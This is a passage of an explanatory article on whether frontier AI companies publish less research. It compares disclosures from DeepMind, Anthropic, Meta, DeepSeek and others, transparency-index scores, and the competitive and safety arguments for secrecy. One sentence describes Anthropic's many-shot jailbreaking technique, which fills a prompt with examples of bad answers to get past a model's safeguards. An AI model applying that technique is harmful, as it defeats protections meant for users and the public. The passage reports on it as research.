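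DeepMind disputed part of this. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws and regularly published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind officially replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. It doesn't appear to have denied the embargo, and ITdaily interpreted the reply as an acknowledgement that the policy had changed.

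Many outlets repeated the story, but they were all summarising one newspaper's interviews, so they don't independently confirm it. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) added a reaction from Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of a Norwegian AI company, who found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But she had no inside knowledge, and the reported restrictions were aimed at generative AI.

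Demis Hassabis has confirmed that AI companies now hold some research back. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) quotes him as saying of the commercial pressure in the industry that "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. His remark does not cover embargoes or unflattering results. He later handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in August 2026.

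DeepMind still publishes a lot, especially in science and mathematics. In July 2024 it announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, had helped it reach silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. It described the method in *Nature* more than a year later, in November 2025. Its reports on Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models, give sizes, token counts and much of the training method.

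In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* supports the report. A DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier and that the public database and prediction server remained available. Some of the researchers now work on Gemini, while others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, or to competitors. Estimates of the departures depend on who is counted. The Financial Times put them at nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind researchers credited on the original papers, while Nolan cites a data company that found 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper had gone.

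Biologists interviewed by Scientific American thought DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team simply because the job was finished. John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself, pointed out that outside groups were already extending the work. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, described the old approach as one of "grand challenges" with a concrete goal for every project, and said that "the strategy has evolved", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. The breakup is not a publication rule, but it may affect what DeepMind has to publish in future, because a researcher who moves from protein folding to Gemini leaves work that DeepMind usually publishes for work that it usually doesn't.

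### Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff, some of whom had led the work on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on March 8, 2023, six days before the GPT-4 report. It sorts the company's research into three types and sets a publication rule for one, capabilities research, which includes work on better reinforcement learning. "We generally don't publish this kind of work", Anthropic wrote, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The company also aimed to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do, even without publishing how they worked. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only once public systems had nearly caught up.

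Anthropic calls the second type alignment capabilities, meaning new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third, alignment science, covers testing how well those methods work and studying what goes on inside a model. The line between the first two types is blurred. Anthropic places reinforcement learning from human feedback in the second, but notes that people in AI safety often debate whether it "really" was safety research, since it also made chatbots commercially useful. Anthropic published a long paper on the technique in April 2022, along with the human preference data. Its policy therefore allowed it to publish a method that made models more valuable, as long as it classed the method as alignment.

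The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the reasons given for the policy have been inconsistent, whether they came from Anthropic or from others speaking for it. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that the company was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings "for competitive purposes", a phrase he does not attribute to anyone by name. The practice he describes is the same as in 2023.

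Anthropic publishes much of its public research on its own websites. Since 2021 it has run the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published there in May 2024, broke down the internal activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million recurring patterns, one of which responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper explained the technique well enough for others to try it on open models, but it did not give Claude 3 Sonnet's size, and nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on that model.

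No conference selects these articles, although outside researchers have commented on some of them at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also publishes at conferences. NeurIPS accepted its 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safeguards by filling the prompt with examples of bad answers. For Claude, Anthropic issues system cards that now contain hundreds of pages on testing and risk. They typically cover the training data in a short passage that names broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users who have agreed to its use.

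### Meta and xAI

In his February 2024 article, Albergotti called Meta the "lone outlier" among the leading American companies because it still made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. That was accurate then, and would remain so for another year. Meta's documents for three generations of Llama show how it changed:

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Llama 4, April 2025 |
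|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Research paper | Technical report | Blog post and model card |
| Largest model released | 65 billion parameters | 405 billion | 400 billion, with 17 billion in use per token |
| Text for that model | 1.4 trillion tokens | 15.6 trillion tokens | About 22 trillion tokens |
| Data sources | Seven, with the share of each | Shares by subject only | Public, licensed and Meta's own; no shares |
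| Hardware | 2,048 processors for about 21 days | Up to 16,384 processors | 2.4 million processor-hours |
| Training settings | Given | Given | Mostly missing |

Meta became less open about training data well before it stopped writing reports. The first LLaMA paper listed seven data sources, one of which included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and writers who later sued Meta cited that disclosure. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta described its sources only in general terms. It still reported everything else in detail. The Llama 3 report even includes a table of hardware failures, which shows that the training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, most often because of faulty processors.

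Meta never issued an equivalent report for Llama 4. Its blog post about the model mentions a new technique, MetaP, for choosing training settings reliably, but does not explain how it works. The post also advertises a high score on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but the score came from an "experimental" version that differed from the one Meta released. A technical report could have shown readers how the two versions differed.

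Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without releasing the weights or the training method. It has since promoted the model much as OpenAI promotes its unreleased one, by announcing results in mathematics. Meta said Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The mathematicians used Meta's ordinary chat window, though, so other people can at least try the same thing.

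In October 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had added another stage of review for papers from FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory. Meta has not published the rule. FAIR was still releasing detailed papers and open models in 2025, including V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict what will happen in videos.

xAI has no comparable record of publishing to retreat from. After the release of Grok-1's weights it did the same for an older model, Grok 2.5, in 2025, but it has described its newer models mainly in announcements and short model cards.

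### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Four months after OpenAI released o1 without explaining it, a Chinese company published a method that produced similar results. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, posted its R1 paper in January 2025, and released the weights with the reasoning visible. The central algorithm, which DeepSeek had introduced in a paper the year before, takes one line. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a simple program gives each a reward *r*, for example 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer *i* then gets a score:

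Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct answers and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns only from questions it answers correctly some of the time. Nobody has to write example solutions or judge the steps in each answer.

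DeepSeek applied this method directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74% that OpenAI reported for o1. The result doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same method, but outsiders no longer needed to know OpenAI's method to get similar results. DeepSeek also described experiments that had failed, and *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

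DeepSeek described the model underneath R1 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024. The report gives the architecture (671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them used per token), the learning rates, the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the cost of the final training run, which DeepSeek put at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. It is hardly more informative about the text itself than OpenAI's report. DeepSeek says it increased the share of mathematics and programming and covered more languages, but lists no sources. It also did not release R1's training problems or training code. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing parts.

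The other Chinese labs leave similar gaps. Alibaba's report on Qwen3, from May 2025, gives the number of layers in each model and divides training into stages. The 36 trillion training tokens include text that earlier Qwen models extracted from documents or wrote themselves, but the report doesn't list the documents. The report on Kimi K2, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot published two months later, is most useful on a problem that had troubled other developers. In very large training runs, some of the values that determine which earlier words a transformer attends to can grow out of control and ruin the training. Moonshot monitored these values and shrank the responsible weights whenever one passed a limit, a method that could save a competitor a lot of money. It reported training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

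These companies also send capabilities research to conferences. A paper by Alibaba's Qwen team won one of the best paper awards at NeurIPS 2025. The team compared more than 30 variants of the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer, and found that adding a simple gate to its output made training more stable and improved the models. Alibaba built the gate into its next generation of models. The award committee praised the team for sharing work that only a company with industrial computing resources could do, at a time when others in the field were becoming less open.

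Chinese companies don't publish everything they build. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model of that generation, launched in September 2025, but has not released the weights. None of the three companies lists its training data in full, so outsiders have no good way to test the most serious accusation against them. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic is a competitor and is relying on its own records. Neither side publishes a full account of the data, which would help to settle the question.

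DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to describe their methods in early 2026. Around the new year, DeepSeek posted a paper on a new way of connecting the layers of a large model that keeps signals from fading or exploding as they pass through. Moonshot then explained in its technical report on Kimi K2.5 how it trained the model to divide a task among several copies of itself working in parallel. Neither company became noticeably more open about where its training text came from.

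## How much frontier companies still publish

The cases so far concern particular models and papers, so they don't show how much companies publish overall. "Publishing less" can mean putting out fewer papers, describing models in less detail, or limiting detailed papers to subjects that would not help a competitor. Paper counts get most of the press coverage, but companies' disclosures about individual models are better evidence of a retreat.

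### Counting papers from AI start-ups

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint on the scientific output of AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how scientists do research, was the first to publicly question why the blood-testing company Theranos lacked peer-reviewed studies. Theranos turned out to be a fraud, and he wondered whether AI companies would show a similar pattern.

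*Science* magazine described the method in an article that Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints at length. The team listed all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for their journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints. It kept those with a company researcher as first or last author. In machine learning, usually the first author did most of the work and the last author leads the group, so this rule excludes papers on which a company only helped. The search produced 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

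That is very little for 317 companies over 28 years. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published almost six times as many papers in 2024 alone. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies (52.4%) had no qualifying paper, while the 16 most productive wrote 59.9% of the total. That averages about 78 papers for each of the top 16 and six for each of the other 135 that published.

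Citations were even more concentrated, with the same 16 companies receiving 92% of them. OpenAI received 39.4%, the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii 26.6% and Hugging Face 6.9%. But papers gather citations for years, so these shares mostly reflect past publishing. Researchers have been citing OpenAI's GPT-3 paper since 2020, and would continue to even if OpenAI never published again.

The most quoted result is that only eight researchers at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, had written five or more of the qualifying papers. Many of those employees don't do research, so the contrast is less extreme than it sounds. The team also seems to have counted only first and last authors, since it identified 1,988 company authors for 2,077 papers, while the GPT-3 paper alone has 31. If so, the eight are people who led five or more papers, and the figure leaves out someone who contributed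 to 20 papers without leading any.

The sample also represents frontier labs poorly. It excludes Google and Meta, which have two of the largest corporate research groups in the field, because they are not private start-ups. Most of the companies it includes have never trained a frontier model. A start-up that sells customer-service software built on another company's model may have no research to publish, so its lack of papers is not evidence of secrecy.

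The counting rules miss much of what companies now release. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told *Science* that many AI companies had moved to blog posts and technical reports, which the team did not track. He thought where a company publishes mattered less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work and build on it. 장 reports in *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편* that the team acknowledged it also could not count research whose authors didn't state their affiliation.

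The effect of these rules probably varies by country. According to the preprint, Chinese unicorns consistently published more papers than American ones. Moonshot, a company in the sample, also released the weights of its new Kimi K3 model that summer, but that release would not add to its total.

The main problem with using the preprint as evidence of a retreat is that the published figures do not show one. The team found that the unicorns accounted for 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about one in a thousand. Herald Business writes that the companies had a leading role in all 950. If that is right, nearly half of the 2,077 papers date from a single year, and the companies' output must have been rising steeply. The Korean version of the report says only that the companies were involved in the 950 papers, in which case that figure could not be compared with the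 2,077. Even a real rise might only mean that there were more AI unicorns in 2025. On either reading, the preprint supports the claim that most AI start-ups publish little or nothing, but not the claim that they publish less than they used to.

The team also compared the companies' valuations with how many papers they had published and found a correlation of 0.017, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 317 companies, chance alone would often produce a correlation as large as 0.1. The researchers concluded that investors almost entirely ignore a company's scientific record. This is plausible, although a few companies with enormous valuations can dominate such a calculation. If the conclusion is right, a start-up that stops publishing has little to fear from its investors.

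### Share and number at the main conferences

Conference papers show change over time better, and they cover Google and Meta. Coakley and colleagues recorded whether each of the 56,800 papers they studied had at least one author who worked for a company. The proportion of experimental papers with such an author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since.

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows percentages. The distinction matters a great deal here because the conferences grew so fast. The totals in the table below are real, while the shares are invented to show the effect:

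| Year | Papers at the five conferences | Share with a company author (invented) | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,620 | 40% | 1,448 |
| 2021 | 6,616 | 40% | 2,646 |
| 2024 | 12,026 | 30% | 3,608 |

In this example, companies' share falls by a quarter between 2021 and 2024, yet they publish 36% more papers.

The number of industry papers fell between 2021 and 2024 only if industry's share in 2024 was below 55% of its 2021 share, because the total number of papers grew by a factor of 1.82, from 6,616 to 12,026. A hypothetical share of 40% in 2021, for example, would have had to fall below 22%. Measured from 2018, the share would have had to fall by about 70%. The totals include a few theoretical papers, which hardly change these thresholds.

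A fall that steep is possible, but if the fall was smaller, companies had more papers at these conferences in 2024 than when their share peaked. Their share would then have fallen because universities increased their output faster than companies did.

The industry category is also very broad, since a paper needs only one company author to be included. The papers that the researchers checked by hand include one from Beihang University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, and another from two Japanese research institutions and CyberAgent, a Tokyo advertising company. The labels are reliable, since the language model agreed with a human reader on about 96% of the 160 papers checked. But a frontier lab could stop submitting papers and barely affect the industry share, if enough other companies continued. The dataset also leaves out journals, workshops and the NeurIPS track for datasets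 and benchmarks, so a company that moved its work to any of those would appear to have published less.

Frontier labs are even less visible in broader counts of AI research. Poleg, in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, uses OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and finds that company researchers appear on only a small minority of AI articles. But most AI articles are not published at leading conferences. Ioannidis's team counted 919,486 papers for 2025, about 76 times as many as the five conferences published in 2024. Poleg also warns that the shares for past years can change when OpenAlex corrects its records of authors' institutions.

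Companies seem to have become more careful about documenting the papers they still submit. For each conference and year, Coakley and colleagues checked whether academic or industry papers more often provided each of seven items, such as open code, open data and a description of the hardware. Academic papers were ahead in most comparisons until 2017, and industry papers have been ahead in most since 2018. Over the whole period, industry led in 200 comparisons and academia in 177, with one tie, and that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

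Counting wins treats a lead of a tenth of a percentage point the same as a lead of ten points, and it gives every item the same weight. At NeurIPS, academic papers shared their code more often than industry papers in each year from 2022 to 2024, while industry papers led on using open data and on specifying which examples were used for training and which for testing. The small replication study behind the paper's estimates suggests that code matters most for repeating an experiment. The industry papers that remain are therefore better documented by this measure, but not in the respect that probably matters most for rebuilding a method.

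### How much companies disclose about each model

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best source on what companies disclose about their main models, which conference papers seldom describe. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored the companies that make these models on transparency three times since October 2023.

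The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator it satisfies. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what is enough to earn the point, and an example. The indicators are in three groups: what went into the model, the model itself, and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concerned what went into the model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data, three on how it processed the data, five on the data's size and composition, and nine on computing.

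Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding). Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The three editions differ in more than their scores, however:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
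|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Researchers gathered public documents | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered documents on the other six |
| Indicators | Original set | Original set | Revised set |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in how the researchers collected information. They asked companies to fill in reports, and the companies revealed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this was easy to disclose, such as the statement that they had not used human labour to create training data. Missing company reports may explain part of the fall in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and six companies, including Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral, did not submit one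 that year.

The researchers also rewrote many of the indicators between 2024 and 2025, merging some, splitting others and adding questions about newer practices, such as training on model-generated text. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have received different scores. Changes in the list of companies also affected the average. The 2025 edition included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored only 14.

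Comparing each company's scores across years avoids the last of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its score, perhaps partly because it did not submit a report. Meta did submit one and still lost about half of its score, which also fits with its not publishing a technical report for Llama 4. The falls at Google, Anthropic and Amazon are small enough that the new indicators could account for them.

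The clearest evidence is that some companies have stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose, which a change in scoring cannot explain. Wan and colleagues found several cases, even among companies with high scores. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, about twice the total for GPT-3, and gave estimates of its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, although its overall score of 66 was among the highest that year.

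The index cannot measure the break in 2023. Its first edition appeared seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, so it has no scores for the years when frontier labs described their models in full. Its average score was also slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023. The index does support the claim that several important companies, Meta above all, disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. Comparing the documents remains the better way to assess the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from PaLM to PaLM 2.

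A company can also score highly without disclosing enough for anyone to rebuild its model, because many of the points are for disclosure about matters such as usage policies, tests and the handling of users' data. In 2023 OpenAI had the second-highest score of the six companies that appear in all three editions, although it had kept the design and training of its main model, GPT-4, secret.

The 2025 results for Chinese companies show the same thing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which all released model weights, averaged 30 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged about 40, calculated from Wan and colleagues' group averages. Yet DeepSeek had explained its training method for reasoning that January, and OpenAI had not. An engineer building a reasoning model would have learned far more from DeepSeek, though OpenAI might have told customers more about how long it keeps their data.

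The scores on individual topics are more informative here. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. They disclosed much more about testing, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, a problem OpenAI had discussed for both GPT-3 and GPT-4.

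The index suggests that some companies can avoid secrecy. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, the next two in the ranking, and business customers may demand more information than the public does. None of the three trains models at the frontier, though, so their example doesn't show what a frontier developer would lose by being open. The five frontier developers and cloud companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

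### What the papers are about

The third possibility is that companies write as many papers as before but on different subjects. If so, they have most likely shifted toward safety research. Anthropic has a policy of publishing safety research while holding back capabilities research, and other companies have fewer commercial reasons to keep safety research secret than capabilities research.

Between January 2020 and March 2025, five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities produced 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178, or about one in eight, dealt with safety and reliability. In their safety and reliability research, the companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. There was little research on risks in medicine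 and finance, or on misinformation and copyright.

The companies also still strongly influence what other safety researchers read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety papers than any of the major American universities.

This is evidence of a shift within safety research. To show that companies had also shifted towards it, replacing capabilities papers with safety papers, someone would have to sort all of their papers by subject and compare the proportions from year to year.

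The categories would make that difficult even with complete data. "Alignment" here includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the blurred line in Anthropic's sorting of its research affects these counts too. The gaps in areas like medicine and copyright are based on keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which would miss a paper that discussed those topics only in its main text.

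Coakley and colleagues similarly suggest that the industry papers still reaching conferences "may be essentially academic research", written by people with academic backgrounds about methods that no longer offer a competitive advantage. That would explain why documentation improved while companies' share of the papers fell. But they did not sort the papers by subject or by how valuable the methods were, so this is a guess about the cause, and they list a breakdown by subfield as future work. Alibaba's prize-winning NeurIPS paper on attention is at least one exception, because it described a technique that the company went on to use in its own models.

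### Methods published and methods used

All of these datasets are built from what companies have made public. None of them measures the share of frontier models' training methods that developers have published in enough detail for others to use. That share would show directly how much frontier labs withhold, and it would not change just because a company published more papers on other topics.

Nobody outside a company has a full list of the methods it uses, and even with one, the share that is public would depend on which methods were counted. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 methods. It takes 40 from published research, develops the other ten itself, and publishes two of those. The public then knows 42 of the 50 methods, or 84%, but two of the ten that the company developed, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows how much of its own work the company withholds.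 Neither accounts for importance, and a new way of training a model to reason may matter more than dozens of small improvements in efficiency.

Outsiders can get a rough first measure of how long methods stay secret by choosing a few important advances and recording when a company first used each one and when anyone first explained how to reproduce it. For reasoning models, the gap was four months, from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1 paper. That shows only how quickly a competitor caught up, because OpenAI still hasn't described its own method.

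## Competition and safety as reasons for withholding research

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving its methods out of the GPT-4 report, and other labs have since cited one or both. The two reasons rest on different facts, and one can stop applying to a lab while the other still does. They are easy to confuse because both support secrecy.

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that competition and safety were both self-evident reasons for withholding research, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, The Verge). He expected safety to become a more salient reason as models became more powerful. Sutskever had made the safety argument privately in 2016, so he had no obvious motive to play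 it down.

### The argument from competition

GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, Sutskever said, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. The argument behind this has three premises, each open to an objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. A rival can use a published method for much less than it cost to discover. | Copying still takes time, skilled staff and hardware, so the discoverer keeps a lead for a while. |
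| 2. Patents do not recover the loss. | The discoverer may own something else that becomes more valuable as the method spreads. |
| 3. The company gains less from publishing than it loses. | Recruits, influence over standards and outside improvements may be worth more than the loss. |

If all three hold, a company that publishes is paying for its rivals' progress and should stop.

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer is the usual example. OpenAI used the design to build its GPT models, which became products that compete with Google's. Google patented parts of the technology, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told *Science* in an article reprinted by Roughly Daily, "I don’t think anybody’s paying Google for that". In the same article, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas compared AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery and still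 protect it with a patent. He said AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing technical advances.

Part of the difference is probably that a drug patent can cover a particular molecule, which a chemist can find in a competitor's pill, while a training method leaves few clear traces in the finished model. A patent holder would struggle to prove that a rival had used the method, particularly now that rivals don't describe theirs.

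The transformer is weaker support for the third premise. Google built PaLM and Gemini on the same design, and researchers elsewhere have spent years improving it at their own expense. When Alibaba's Qwen team published its gate for the attention mechanism, Google could read the paper too. Google certainly gave up a head start by publishing the design, but nobody knows how far it would have got alone or how soon another group would have found something similar.

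Companies can also have commercial reasons to publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed several in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Publishing can help with recruitment, because researchers like to publish and build reputations. It also lets managers compare their teams' work with outside standards. And a company may profit if it owns an asset that the new idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore deposits, and benefits even if other mines copy it. Alibaba, which rents out computing as well as developing models, may benefit similarly when other people run Qwen. OpenAI depends far more on selling access to its models, so it has less to gain that way.

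Outsiders also do unpaid work on a widely used method. DeepSeek, for example, could use whatever Hugging Face learned from trying to reconstruct R1. If enough outsiders adopt a company's designs, the designs become a standard, and new recruits already know them.

An invented example shows how these gains and losses interact. Two companies each discover one method. Any company that uses a method gains 3, and the discoverer loses 2 if its rival uses it too. The first company's results are:

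| | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Company withholds | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |

The company does better by withholding its research, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both withhold and each gets a payoff of 3, although each would get 4 if both published. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If publishing also brings in recruits worth more than 2, it becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

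This would explain how a lab could stop publishing without changing its mind about openness. While language models earned little, a rival's use of a published method did little damage, and the good recruits that publishing attracted easily made up for it. Once the models became major products, a rival's use of a method did more damage.

The competitive reason for withholding research weakens once rivals catch up, because a company loses little by describing a method they already have. Competition is therefore a better reason for a delay, such as DeepMind's reported six-month embargo, than for permanent secrecy. Since DeepSeek's R1 paper, OpenAI can hardly be protecting the basic idea behind o1, though it may still have refinements worth protecting.

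None of this shows that secrecy benefits anyone except the company. Bostrom considered an old economic argument that firms invest less in research if they can't keep the returns, and weighed it against the waste of companies repeating each other's work. He found no general answer on whether a rule requiring openness would speed up or slow down progress.

### The argument from safety

The safety argument needs one more premise, because it has to show that secrecy is worth its cost to everyone:

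| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. A published method also reaches people who would use it carelessly or maliciously. | Anyone able to use it may be able to discover it too. |
| 2. It helps them do harm more than it helps others prevent harm. | Outside researchers need the details to find flaws and build defences. |
| 3. Withholding it delays them long enough to matter. | Staff change employers, and other labs publish. |
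| 4. The delay is worth what secrecy costs. | Secrecy weakens outside checks and concentrates knowledge in a few companies. |

Sutskever argued mainly for the first premise, telling The Verge that at some point it would be easy to do a great deal of harm with these models. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." But the danger he described comes mostly from giving people the model itself, and the GPT-4 report left out much more than the weights. Knowing how many layers GPT-4 has does not give someone a model that could help them build a weapon. Sutskever also predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss less than two and a half years later.

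Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the second premise its most careful examination in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They noticed that AI researchers who defended full publication were borrowing arguments from computer security, where openness often favours the defender. If someone publishes a flaw in a program, the vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. In other fields, publication can help defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Similarly, knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a shelter against nuclear weapons.

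Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI is often hard to patch because it exploits social habits. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls and tolerate false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

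Their analysis leaves out the general benefits of science, as they acknowledge, and it relies on examples without measuring how often either side gains. The misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 mostly did not occur, which is a reason for caution about predictions of this kind.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the lab releases. A scientific insight helps groups just short of the frontier, code helps less skilled users, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

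Hardly anyone except companies and governments with enormous data centres could use a new way to train an enormous model. The readers a lab would worry about on safety grounds are therefore largely its competitors, which is one reason outsiders struggle to tell safety motives from competitive ones. More people could use methods that lower the cost of training, or that small groups can apply to open weights, as they can with DeepSeek's reasoning method.

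Bostrom worried about careless competitors. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose making an advanced system controllable takes six months of work after the system is otherwise ready. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, while one with a month's lead would have to give up its position to do so. In a close race, any safety measure that makes a system slower also puts its developer at a disadvantage. Bostrom thought openness would do less damage in the early years, because anything published then would have spread widely before the final stage anyway.

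This argument assumes that labs will use their lead for safety, when they could as easily use it to build the next model. It also assumes that secrecy produces a lead. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted only four months, although it might have been even shorter if OpenAI had published its method.

### The costs of secrecy

Bostrom also gave one of the better arguments against withholding. He suggested that people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on the abilities. A program visibly fails when it can't solve a problem, while a dangerous flaw may stay hidden for years. Outsiders are therefore especially useful for safety, because they have less reason for optimism. He favoured sharing safety techniques and letting outside researchers contribute, as far as developers could without revealing too much else.

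Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that wider study of models helps people develop safeguards, and said OpenAI had given some academic institutions access. Researchers with access can find out what a model does, but they still can't see its training data, which Ben Schmidt wanted so that he could judge where the model would fail. Schmidt told The Verge that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow.

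Secrecy also gives a few companies knowledge that nobody else has, and lets a company that profits from withholding a method decide how dangerous that method is. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI (AI with general human-level abilities). Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Verge that OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good, but that she did not think individual companies should make such decisions. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

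### Telling the motives apart

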